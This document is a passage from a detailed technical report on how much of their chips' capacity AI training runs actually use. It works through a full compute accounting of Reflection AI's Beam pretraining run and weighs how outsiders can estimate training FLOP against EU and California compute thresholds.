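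Some researchers calculate utilization against the speed a chip can reach in practice instead of its rated peak. *Deep Ignorance* reports both percentages. Its 558 TFLOP/s is 56% of the H100's rated 989, but 70% of the 794.5 that an engineering handbook lists as the fastest achievable matrix multiplication. The second percentage better shows how much room for improvement remained, but multiplying it by the rated peak would overestimate the training FLOP by almost a quarter.

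Even the researchers running an experiment may not have a figure for their chips' peak speed. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) compares two training systems on Huawei's Ascend chips using a peak of about 353 TFLOP/s, which the researchers calculated by dividing the speed in their logs by the logged MFU. They used the same peak for both systems, so the comparison between them is sound. Comparing either system's MFU with another Ascend result would require knowing that the other developer had used the same peak.

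Scaling efficiency, which readers can easily mistake for MFU, measures how much of its original speed each processor keeps as a training system uses more of them. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Intel training system on the Aurora supercomputer kept about 90% of its speed per GPU tile when it grew from 384 to 12,288 tiles (each of Aurora's GPUs has two). A run that began at 10% MFU and one that began at 40% could both have a scaling efficiency of 90%.

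### Differences in real speed

Comparing TFLOP/s on similar chips avoids the choice of peak, but large gaps remain. NVIDIA's benchmark of DeepSeek-V3 reached 1,233 TFLOP/s per GB300, while Beam averaged 405 on the Max-Q version of the same chip. The difference is a factor of 3.0, and the published numbers make it possible to divide it up roughly:

| Source of the difference | Factor |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA counts more than six FLOP per active parameter | 1.17 |
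| Beam's average includes slow periods after restarts | 1.17 |
| NVIDIA used FP8 and Reflection AI mostly BF16 | 1.22 |
| Everything else | 1.82 |

The first factor comes from NVIDIA's token throughput. At 4,730 tokens per second, and six FLOP per token for each of 37 billion active parameters, a GB300 performs 1,050 TFLOP/s rather than 1,233. The second is the ratio of Beam's steady MFU (21%) to its average MFU (18%). The third is the speedup NVIDIA measured when it switched the same model from BF16 to FP8 on GB200s. The speedup on GB300s may be somewhat different.

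Counting rules and averaging periods therefore account for a factor of about 1.4, and real differences in speed for a factor of about 2.2. The last row of the table combines several differences. Beam's cluster was 24 times as large, its chips' peak throughput was about a tenth lower, and its router didn't have to send equal numbers of tokens to every expert. Beam also has fewer active parameters than DeepSeek-V3, so each token requires less arithmetic that can overlap with communication. The published data don't show how much each of these differences contributed, or how much came from NVIDIA's skill in tuning its own chips.

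**Newer chips** lower MFU even when speed doesn't fall. Beam's GB300s and Llama 3's H100s each did about 400 TFLOP/s of useful arithmetic, mostly in BF16, but Beam's MFU is less than half of Llama 3's because a GB300's peak is 2.3 times an H100's. A dense model of Llama 3's size would presumably run much faster on GB300s, so Beam's lower MFU also reflects its MoE design.

**Model size** can matter as well. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in *Mecellem Models* ran at only about 20% MFU on H100s. A counting error is unlikely, because its fastest phase processed 7.35 million tokens per second on 400 GPUs, or 19% MFU at six FLOP per parameter per token. Small models have small matrices and do less arithmetic between exchanges of data, which can lower utilization. But Ai2's 7-billion-parameter model, only about four times as large, reached 43%, so size probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

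**Text length** can raise or lower utilization. Llama 3's MFU fell from 41% to 38% when Meta moved to much longer texts, but longer texts raised utilization in NVIDIA's tests of Qwen3-235B.

**Software** may be the hardest cause of these differences to see from outside, because it can change while the model and chips stay the same. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that optimizations Huawei developed for Pangu Ultra MoE raised a smaller model's MFU by 35% in relative terms, enough to turn 22% into 30%. Vooturi and colleagues made training up to 1.71 times as fast on Aurora with new programs for the experts' calculations and a new way of dividing the parameter updates. NVIDIA describes its benchmark results as a snapshot of one software version, not a limit.

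Tuning often produces a smaller gain than a simple calculation predicts. One of the two overlap schemes that Tao and colleagues dropped split each batch in two, so that one half could exchange tokens while the other ran matrix multiplications on the Tensor Cores. The exchanges took about 15% of GPU time, so hiding them completely would have made training at most 17% faster. But running both kinds of work at once made the exchanges take almost twice as long and the matrix multiplications 20% longer, so the actual gain was 1%. This was too little to justify the complexity of combining the scheme with pipeline parallelism.

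Longer runs justify more tuning. The main training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days on 128 H100s. Making it 10% faster would have saved 11 hours, less time than an engineer might spend finding the improvement. On Llama 3's cluster, the same improvement over 54 days would have saved almost five days, or 1.9 million GPU-hours.

Sarkar and colleagues used a performance model to estimate MFU for different layouts, or ways of dividing up their MoE models. Its average error was below 15% for each of three model sizes, and for the two larger sizes it correctly identified the five fastest layouts in every test. A developer could therefore test a handful of layouts on the real cluster instead of dozens.

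### xAI's 11%

In spring 2026, Business Insider and then The Information reported on an internal memo at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that xAI had around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs and that its MFU had been about 11% "in recent weeks", according to a person who had seen the memo's data. A researcher at a rival company told her this was appallingly low, although most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40%.

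The report doesn't establish whether 11% was the average for one training run, all training jobs or the entire fleet. Palazzolo's explanation fits a fleet-wide average better. She describes training as "bursty", with periods of heavy use followed by quieter ones while researchers study the results and decide what to do next. These pauses leave chips idle between jobs but don't lower the MFU of a job while it runs. But companies normally calculate MFU for individual jobs, and would need a special calculation to include idle chips or chips serving customers.

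If 11% was the MFU of a large run in progress, each xAI chip was doing little more than a quarter as much useful arithmetic as each chip training Llama 3, assuming similar chips and MFU measured against the same peak throughput. If 11% was an average that included idle chips, xAI could have been training at a respectable 40% on 27.5% of its GPUs, or at 22% on half of them.

The 11% MFU would also be less alarming if it was measured against the FP8 peak, because it would then be 22% against the BF16 peak. The average may also have included reinforcement learning, where utilization is much lower. The figure seems more likely to describe the whole fleet, but the evidence is too weak to use 11% in an estimate for any particular xAI model.

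Some later coverage treated xAI's 11% MFU as the share of its GPUs in use. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, equates it with about 60,000 GPUs. That is the number of GPUs that could do the same arithmetic at peak speed, which no large run comes close to, so it doesn't show that the other 490,000 were idle. If MFU did measure the share of GPUs in use, Meta would have used only 6,700 of the 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3.

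Mujtaba also contrasts xAI with Meta and Google, which he says get 43% and 46% from their fleets. He gives no source for either number, but they almost certainly come from older single-run results. Llama 3 had an MFU of 43% on 8,192 H100s in 2024, and PaLM had 46.2% in 2022. He is therefore comparing what may be a fleet average with two of the best-known single-run results, one of them on chips from 2022.

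NVIDIA's internal clusters are a fairer comparison. Their average training MFU is about 20%, still almost twice xAI's figure, although it covers only jobs with a reported MFU. Mujtaba reports that xAI aimed to reach 50%. Only two runs in the table exceed that, and both trained dense models. As a fleet-wide average, 50% would be far above anything NVIDIA has reported.

Later reporting points to problems with xAI's hardware as well as its software. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on the Memphis data centre, which SpaceX had taken over along with xAI. SpaceX had trouble with delays when it connected the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and the site had an ageing network and several generations of NVIDIA chips. These problems could lower the MFU of a run across all three sites, but neither report shows that they caused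 the 11%.

SpaceX rented the Memphis site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. By November, renting out AI computing brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen (2026), *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, and Musk had warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs. Because outside customers are willing to pay for the same chips, idle time now clearly means lost rental income.

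### Which results become public

Companies that publish utilization figures often have something to sell. NVIDIA's benchmarks promote its chips and software, and *Pangu Ultra MoE* presents its 30% utilization as evidence that Huawei's chips can train the largest MoE models. Such figures can still be accurate, but companies have little reason to publish low ones. Reflection AI is an exception, having reported 18% for its main pretraining run.

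Developers also choose which of their own runs to report. The best-tuned training runs on NVIDIA's fleet had roughly twice the average utilization. If other developers have a similar spread and publish mainly their best runs, a typical job would run at about half the published rate. But one company's fleet is weak evidence for that ratio, and a fleet's jobs include many small experiments that aren't worth tuning. Developers probably put more effort into tuning their largest runs than their average jobs.

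The averaging period usually raises the reported figure too. If Llama 3's 41% was typical, Meta's effective training time of over 90% implies a utilization of at least 37% across the whole run. *Mecellem Models* reports medians that leave out checkpoints and validation. *EngGPT2* reports a peak of 31%, so the run's average must have been lower.

Calendar dates can cause the opposite error, an overestimate of how long a run used the machine. The Swiss-built Apertus 1.5 models trained on a shared research supercomputer, with 512 nodes for the 70-billion-parameter version. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that for part of the project, training could continue only at night and on weekends. Multiplying the number of nodes by the days between start and finish would therefore count many hours when other researchers were using the machine.

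Selection makes any trend over time hard to interpret. Epoch AI found that utilization grew 1.1-fold per year among 22 leading models, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.0 to 1.2. Over four years, that range would mean anything from no improvement to a doubling. At the central estimate, better utilization would explain about 7% of the growth in training compute.

The trend is a poor basis for predicting current runs. If utilization grew 1.1-fold per year, a developer that achieved 40% in 2022 would reach 59% in 2026, more than any run in the table. Developers have since moved towards MoE models, narrower number formats and chips with much higher peak FLOP/s, which all tend to lower utilization even when training becomes faster.

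Most developers don't publish enough for anyone to check their utilization. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined the documentation for 41 releases of models whose parameters anyone can download. Only two met their criterion for disclosing the compute used in the final training run, and only two met the one for development time. Some of the other developers had published GPU-hours or a compute budget, but didn't meet the strict criteria because they gave too little detail about the method or the stage of training.

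Disclosure doesn't reliably improve with newer models. The overall score for pretraining disclosure fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. Ai2's OLMo 2 met the criterion for final training compute, but Olmo 3 didn't, even though Ai2 published Olmo 3's speed and MFU. Islam and Zaman count a detail from an earlier release only if the developer says it still applies, so a score can fall just because the developer didn't say so.

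These are the open models, whose parameters outsiders can at least inspect. Islam and Zaman didn't score closed models, but they cite earlier research that found OpenAI's documentation became less informative about how it developed its GPT models. They also cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers rather than single releases and found persistent gaps in information about compute.

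Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published an MFU for any of its leading models. The last MFU Google published for a leading model seems to be PaLM's, from 2022. For Gemini, Google has published goodput but not the speed of training between stoppages. Without active parameter and token counts, outsiders can't calculate that speed.

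## What does a full account of one run look like?

Reflection AI has published nearly all the figures needed to calculate how much of its installed chips' capacity went to useful arithmetic during the pretraining of its Beam model. The run used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11% of what the GPUs in its 96 racks could have performed at peak speed over the same 21.9 days. An estimate based only on the number of GPUs and days, with an assumed utilization of 40%, would have been 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times the actual figure.

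### Capacity that never reached the run

A rack holds 18 servers with four GPUs each. Reflection AI used the 16 best-performing servers in each rack for the run and kept the other two as spares. The company's scheduler also allocates servers in groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16, and a rack has room for only one group of 16. The run therefore had 6,144 of the 6,912 installed GPUs, or 89%. Leaving out the weakest servers may have made up for some of the lost capacity, because one slow chip can slow down all the others.

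The run lasted 21.9 days from start to end. Reflection AI used the cluster for other purposes during 1.7 of those days, which left 20.2 days, or 92%, for Beam.

### The restarts

Training had to recover 103 times, or about once every 4.7 hours over those 20.2 days. That is one recovery per 29,000 GPU-hours, compared with one unexpected interruption per 50,700 for Llama 3 405B. Beam's count may include some planned restarts, so its hardware wasn't necessarily that much less reliable.

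The causes ranged from faulty memory to expired login credentials, which crashed the job partway through the run. Failed network cards were harder to detect because a bug in the communication software kept it from reporting them as errors, so the job hung until a timer stopped it. Reflection AI also had several power failures that shut down its entire fleet, though it doesn't tie them to this run.

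The median time from a failure to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. Detecting the fault, shutting down the job and finding replacement machines took 5.5 minutes, and starting the training software took another 4.2. On the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, loading the checkpoint and data alone took a median of 31 minutes. Beam's checkpoints were 7.7 TB each. Only some of the chips read them from storage, and those chips passed the contents to the rest over the network. The machines also kept compiled GPU code on their own disks, so they didn't have to recompile it after every restart.

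Restarts of typical length explain only a small part of the lost time. At 9.7 minutes each, 103 restarts would take 17 hours. After each failure, the run also had to repeat any steps since its last checkpoint, and it saved a checkpoint every 250 steps. Each step processed about 50 million tokens and took roughly three seconds, so the average failure would have lost about six minutes of work, or ten hours over the whole run. Restarts and repeated steps together would account for a little over one day.

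The reported goodput of 77.0% implies a much larger loss of 3.3 to 4.6 days, depending on whether it counts the 1.7 days of other use as lost time. At least two days must therefore have gone to a minority of much longer stoppages or rollbacks, which a median doesn't show.

### The slow return to full speed

After each restart, training resumed well below its usual speed. MFU took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal level and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before it had fully recovered.

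Reflection AI calls this the "MFU climb" and counts it against MFU, because a slow step is still productive under goodput if its result is kept in the final model. Steady-state MFU was 21%, but the average over all executed steps was 18%. Spread over 103 recoveries, the difference equals about half an hour of steady-state training per restart, three times the median delay before the first resumed step. Fewer restarts would therefore raise both MFU and goodput.

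Even the steady 21% is well below Llama 3's 41%. Recomputation doesn't explain the gap, since Beam's pretraining didn't need any. Uneven routing doesn't explain it either, at least by the end, when the busiest expert received only 4% more tokens than under an equal split.

Reflection AI traced some of the shortfall to software. The program that normalized each layer's numbers occupied so many of the chip's processing blocks that communication had to wait. Replacing it cut the step time by 10%. Collecting statistics on the model's health also took time. The original method took about 15 seconds for each step it recorded, so the company ran it only once every 100 steps. A new system took about one second and recorded every tenth step, which still averages 0.1 seconds per step, or around 3% of the step time.

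### Fixes for the last fifth

Reflection AI relaunched the job for the final 20% of the steps with all the fixes it had accumulated, including better detection of hardware faults, new alert thresholds and a different checkpoint frequency. Goodput rose from 73.2% before the relaunch to 92.3% after it.

The last part took only 3.4 days, though. At the earlier rate, it would have had about 17 recoveries, and one extra day of outage would have lowered its goodput to about 71%. The fixes probably account for much of the improvement, but some of it may have been luck.

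### Two counts of the training FLOP

The first count uses the model and its data. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) = 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP

The second uses the hardware. The 21.9 days contain 1.89 million seconds, and Reflection AI's BF16 peak is 2,250 TFLOP/s:

6,144 × (1.89 × 10^6) × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.18 × 0.77 = 3.63 × 10^24 FLOP

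The hardware count is about 8% higher. Rounding explains at most three percentage points of that gap, because an MFU reported as 18% could be as low as 17.5%.

The 1.7 days when the cluster did other work are a likelier cause of the difference. Reflection AI describes the 77.0% as covering the full 21.9 days, including those 1.7 days. If it covers only the remaining 20.2 days, the hardware count falls to 3.34 × 10^24, the same as the first count.

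The relaunch offers a rough check. At 92.3% goodput, the last fifth of the steps took 3.1 productive days, so the whole run would take 15.7 productive days at the same pace. That is closer to 77.0% of 20.2 days (15.6) than to 77.0% of 21.9 days (16.9). The check isn't conclusive, because more frequent restarts may have made the earlier steps slower.

The exact match is partly a coincidence, because the two counts use different sets of parameters. Reflection AI leaves the input embedding out of its MFU formula. The matrices in Beam's published architecture add up to 22.7 billion active parameters without the input embedding and 23.4 billion with it, so the advertised figure evidently includes it. Excluding the embedding lowers the first count to 3.24 × 10^24, which makes the hardware count 3% higher, a difference that rounding could roughly explain. Both counts omit attention, which would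 add about 2%.

None of these corrections moves the total far from 3.3 × 10^24. Both counts rely on Reflection AI's own numbers, so their agreement shows that the account is internally consistent but does not independently verify it.

The table applies the losses in order, treating goodput as a share of the 20.2 days.

| What remains | FLOP | Share of installed peak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| All 6,912 GPUs at BF16 peak for 21.9 days | 2.94 × 10^25 | 100% |
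| The 6,144 GPUs assigned to the run | 2.62 × 10^25 | 89% |
| The 20.2 days available for Beam | 2.41 × 10^25 | 82% |
| Time spent on steps kept in the final model | 1.86 × 10^25 | 63% |
| Arithmetic at the steady MFU of 21% | 3.90 × 10^24 | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic at the average MFU of 18% | 3.34 × 10^24 | 11.4% |

Whole-run utilization of the assigned GPUs was 12.8% over the full 21.9 days. Multiplying MFU by goodput gives 13.9%, which is slightly too high if goodput leaves out 1.7 of those days.

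### The same run from outside

Suppose an analyst knows only that 6,144 GB300s ran for 21.9 days. A utilization of 40% is a common guess. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which projects the computing available to leading AI companies, assumes it, and *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) bases its estimates on the 38–43% that Meta reported for Llama 3.1. With 40% and no stoppages, the analyst would calculate:

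6,144 × (1.89 × 10^6) × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.40 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

This estimate is 3.1 times the count from parameters and tokens. Most of the error comes from the assumed MFU of 40%, which is 2.2 times the real average. Ignoring failures multiplies the estimate by another 1.3, and ignoring the 1.7 days multiplies it by 1.08. The estimate is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Beam's pretraining would have needed a whole-run utilization of 38% to reach that threshold.

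The error grows if the analyst also miscounts the chips or picks the wrong peak:

| GPUs counted | Peak per GPU (TFLOP/s) | Estimate at 40% | Ratio to 3.34 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,144 assigned | 2,250 (BF16) | 1.05 × 10^25 | 3.1 |
| 6,912 installed | 2,250 (BF16) | 1.18 × 10^25 | 3.5 |
| 6,144 assigned | 4,500 (FP8) | 2.09 × 10^25 | 6.3 |
| 6,912 installed | 4,500 (FP8) | 2.35 × 10^25 | 7.0 |

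Reflection AI trained Beam mostly in BF16, but an analyst could easily assume it used FP8, because the company offers the finished model in FP8 and FP4. The analyst could also take the FP8 rating of 720 petaFLOP/s per rack from NVIDIA's product page without noticing that it assumes sparsity. Using that rating for all 96 racks gives a total of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 16 times too much.

The figures in the introduction to Reflection AI's technical report can lead to an overestimate of the run's compute. The introduction gives a training time of "under four weeks", a steady MFU of 21% and the 92.3% goodput from the end of the run. Applying those two percentages to the full 21.9 days gives 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about 50% too high. Using four weeks instead gives 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the real amount. The averages needed for an accurate estimate appear only in the infrastructure chapter.

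Epoch AI rates an estimate "Confident" if it should be within a factor of three of the truth nine times out of ten, and it gives this rating to estimates that assume a typical utilization of 30–50%. For Beam, assuming 30% would have kept the estimate within a factor of three, while assuming 40% would have put it slightly outside. Epoch AI wouldn't need to assume a utilization for Beam, though, because it prefers to count operations whenever a developer publishes enough about the model.

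### How typical is Beam?

Several of Beam's losses probably occurred because the company was new to very large runs. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Beam was the first open model Reflection AI released. Many of the fixes were in place only for the last fifth of the steps, and a developer that had already completed several such runs would presumably start with similar fixes.

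New hardware may have contributed too. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on 2,048 B300s, in one of the first large runs on that chip. The run had recurring GPU faults, which firmware updates gradually reduced. Early versions of the training software didn't fully support the chip, some later ones ran more slowly on it, and an upgrade late in the run made training about 5% faster. Later runs on the same chip should have fewer of these problems.

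Beam's low MFU looks less unusual for a mixture-of-experts model. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares models with different numbers of experts. Average MFU fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32, and the models with 32 experts needed a median of 1.69 times as many GPU-hours as matched models with one. Those models had well under a billion parameters, so the exact percentages may not apply to Beam, which has 256 experts per layer. But *EngGPT2* reports an average MFU of about 21%, with a peak ten points higher, over roughly 23 days on up to 512 A100s, which are much older chips than Beam's.

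A single percentage can't describe hardware utilization even for Beam. After pretraining, Reflection AI trained the model on longer texts, and median MFU fell to 7.7% at lengths of up to 512,000 tokens. Goodput in that phase was 86.1%, higher than in pretraining as a whole. Part of the drop in MFU must come from the formula, which leaves out attention. The 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP total excludes both this long-text training and the reinforcement learning that followed.

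Llama 3 405B's whole-run utilization was probably at least 37%, almost three times Beam's, so the usual guess of 40% would have been nearly right for it. Llama 3 405B is a dense model that an experienced developer trained on H100s. Beam differed in all three respects, and we can't tell from one run how much each difference mattered.

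## How should an outsider allow for unknown utilization?

An outsider who knows only the chips and the duration of a pretraining run should assume that it achieved roughly 10–50% of the chips' BF16 peak over the whole run. The top of that range gives five times as many FLOP as the bottom. For a large dense model from an experienced developer, 30–50% is wide enough. The uncertainty often doesn't affect whether a run crosses a legal compute threshold, because many runs are far above or below the threshold at any plausible utilization.

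### Two methods and the facts they need

An analyst can estimate training FLOP from the hardware or from the model's architecture, and each method needs different facts.

| | Hardware-based | Architecture-based |
|---|---|---|
| Facts needed | Chip type and number, running time, number format, utilization | Active parameters, training tokens, and text lengths if attention is a large share |
| Who else may know them | Cloud providers and chip sellers | Usually nobody outside the company |
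| Likeliest mistake | A wrong utilization or peak | A missing training phase |

Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based method for regulators, who can ask the developer for its utilization. Epoch AI, which often has to guess utilization, prefers to count operations. The hardware-based method works for any training technique, but it can't separate two kinds of work done on the same chips, which is a problem if the law counts only one of them.

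The two methods agree well when developers publish enough for both calculations. Erben and colleagues report that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 such models in Epoch AI's database. The comparison covers only these models, so it doesn't measure the error when utilization is undisclosed. For Beam, the hardware estimate was too high by 8% with measured utilization and by a factor of 3.1 with an assumed utilization of 40%.

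Erben and colleagues suggest reporting the harmonic mean of the two estimates. Averaging makes little difference when the estimates nearly agree. For Beam, they differ threefold if utilization is assumed to be 40%, and the mean would be 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP, still about 50% too high. It is better to treat a disagreement that large as a sign that one of the inputs is wrong.

### Epoch AI's default values

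In 2022, Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommended assuming 30% utilization for large language models and 40% for other networks. The evidence included both measurements and guesses. Epoch AI's own tests of image-recognition networks on single GPUs gave 30–75%. Published results for large language models included 25% for GPT-3, 43–52% for NVIDIA and its research partners, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. OpenAI had assumed 33% in an earlier analysis, and a draft report on AI timelines gave subjective estimates of 25% for well-optimized projects and 10% for the rest.

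Epoch AI now uses a utilization range of 30–50% and estimates missing values from comparable models of the same period. There may be few such models when the type of chip or model is new.

Epoch AI's confidence ratings reflect other uncertainties besides utilization. If only the utilization is unknown, Epoch AI still rates an estimate "Confident", meaning within a factor of three. If the number format is also unknown, the rating may drop to "Likely", or within a factor of ten. Epoch AI rates its GPT-4 estimate "Speculative", or within a factor of 31, because the running time and hardware come from second-hand reports.

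Many compute estimates don't use utilization. Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2025. It estimated compute for seven of them from parameters and tokens, and for many others from benchmark scores. To estimate from benchmarks, Epoch AI fits a curve of scores against training compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its scores. In tests on models with known compute, the average error was a factor of 2.2.

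Hardware or cost figures contributed to the estimates for only a handful of the 33 models. Epoch AI estimated xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so it would be above 10^25 even if that estimate were ten times too high. Mistral Large is much closer to the threshold. Epoch AI divided its reported training cost by a GPU rental price to get chip-hours, then assumed a utilization rate to reach an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If actual utilization was a tenth lower, the model would fall below 10^25.

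### What the EU counts as training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two thresholds for training compute. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Above 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

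The lower threshold reflects what developers typically spend on a model with about a billion parameters. The Commission gives eight examples, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Two of them rest on chip-hours and an assumed utilization of 50%. One is an image model that took 200,000 hours on A100s:

200,000 × 3,600 × (300 × 10^12) × 0.50 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

This model is over the threshold only if its utilization was above 46%, which few published runs have reached. The other example, a language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train, is above 10^23 FLOP at any utilization over 8%.

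The Commission uses a narrower count for the lower threshold, covering only computing that directly contributes to parameter updates. For 10^25, it uses a cumulative count:

| Included in the cumulative count | Need not be included |
|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Activation recomputation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
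| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into the final one | Training a larger model from which this one learns by distillation |
| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Evaluations and failed experiments |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Reinforcement learning rollouts appear to count too, since the model generates them privately for its own training. A hardware-based estimate then has to include the chips that generate this data, at their own much lower utilization. Erben and colleagues would also count rollouts, because rollouts depend on the model's current state, but would exclude synthetic data that could be reused for other models.

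The Commission's hardware formula includes "GPU utilisation" but doesn't define it. The Commission excludes recomputation, which implies a figure like MFU, and averages over the "duration of use", which implies that stoppages lower the figure. Whole-run utilization is therefore the right input. A developer who instead used the GPU utilization that NVIDIA's monitoring tools display, often near 90%, could overstate its FLOP several times over. The formula also requires the peak for the number format in use, because the Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision.

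Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, and they must document their assumptions. If utilization is the only unknown, an assumed 40% meets this standard when the true value is between 28% and 52%. A developer with good logs should easily achieve this accuracy, but an outsider usually can't. Even a compliant estimate can leave a model's status uncertain, because the true value behind a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25.

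A developer may also have to make the estimate before training ends, because it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 FLOP. A forecast based on short tests would leave out the restarts and slow periods of a real run, so it would probably be too high.

These guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the compute thresholds among the amending law's provisions and still gives 10^23 as the figure for general-purpose models.

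The upper threshold may change. Erben and colleagues proposed 10^26 because they expected 10^25 to cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

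California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, already uses the higher number. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Ranges for different states of knowledge

The ranges below are shares of the BF16 peak, estimated by judgement from the published runs without a statistical model. The FLOP column applies them to the earlier hypothetical cluster of 5,000 chips, which could perform 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at peak.

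| What the outsider knows | Whole-run utilization | Highest ÷ lowest | FLOP in 100 days | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and days of pretraining | 10–50% | 5 | 4.3 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| Also: large dense model, BF16, experienced developer | 30–50% | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also: mixture-of-experts model, BF16 or FP8 | 12–40% | 3.3 | 5.2 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 | Unclear |
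| The chips did only reinforcement learning | 2–10% | 5 | 8.6 × 10^23 to 4.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Chip counters averaged 30%, all in BF16 | 20–30% | 1.5 | 8.6 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| Developer's logs imply 27% | 24–30% | 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

When only the number of chips and days is known, the bottom of the utilization range is a little below Beam's 12.8%, and the top is close to MegaScale's 55% MFU reduced for typical stoppages. An analyst who needs a single number could use 22%, which is off by at most a factor of 2.2 if the range is right. Most large published runs were above 22%, but an estimate based on 40% could be four times too high.

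The BF16 peak is the safer basis for an estimate when the number format is unknown. FP8 runs with published speeds reached 34–49% of the BF16 peak, which is within the 10–50% range. Applying that range to the FP8 peak instead would double every estimate. FP4 training could exceed the range.

For dense models, Llama 3's whole-run utilization of at least 37% is near the middle of the range. Small models can fall below it. For mixture-of-experts models, knowing the number format may help more. DeepSeek-V3 used FP8 and averaged about 35% of the BF16 peak, while Beam and EngGPT2 trained mostly in 16-bit formats and averaged 18% and 21% MFU, not counting time lost to stoppages. An analyst could reasonably use the upper half of the range for FP8 and the lower half for BF16, though so few runs support this rule only weakly.

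**Counters or logs.** Counters give only an upper limit because they include recomputation, padding and repeated steps, so the range extends down to two thirds of the reading. Logs are better because they can contain the token count. The 10% margin in the table, which is slightly wider than the gap between Beam's two estimates, applies only if the analyst recalculates the FLOP from tokens and active parameters. An MFU copied from the training software can be wrong by a factor of three.

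### When utilization decides the legal outcome

An analyst can turn the calculation around and ask what utilization a run would have needed to reach the threshold:

utilization needed = threshold ÷ (chips × running time × peak throughput)

If the answer is above 50%, the run almost certainly stayed below the threshold. If it is under 10%, the run almost certainly crossed it. Between those values, the chips and days don't settle the question. For H100s and their BF16 peak, the limits are:

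| Threshold | Below the threshold if the run took less than | Above the threshold if it took more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 56,000 H100-hours | 280,000 H100-hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 5.6 million H100-hours | 28 million H100-hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 56 million H100-hours | 280 million H100-hours |

For GB300s with a BF16 peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, the hours should be divided by about 2.5.

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.7 million hours on H800s, which have the same BF16 peak as H100s, so it used less than 10^25 FLOP at any plausible utilization. The 54 days of training that Meta documented for Llama 3 405B took 21 million H100-hours, or between 7.6 × 10^24 and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP at 10–50% utilization. Knowing that the model is dense raises the bottom of that range to 2.3 × 10^25, which puts the run above 10^25 even without utilization data.

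### Is utilization a minor uncertainty?

Some analysts treat utilization as nearly constant. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* argues that utilization has varied less than twofold among large training runs over six years, because better software has mostly offset the growing communication overhead in larger clusters. Published results for dense models largely support this. Reported MFU was between 41% and 56% for Llama 3, PaLM, MegaScale and the larger Olmo 3 model.

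Other unknowns are often larger than utilization. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of the training hardware for at least 40% of the 3,876 top models it examined. An analyst needs to know which chip was used before estimating its utilization.

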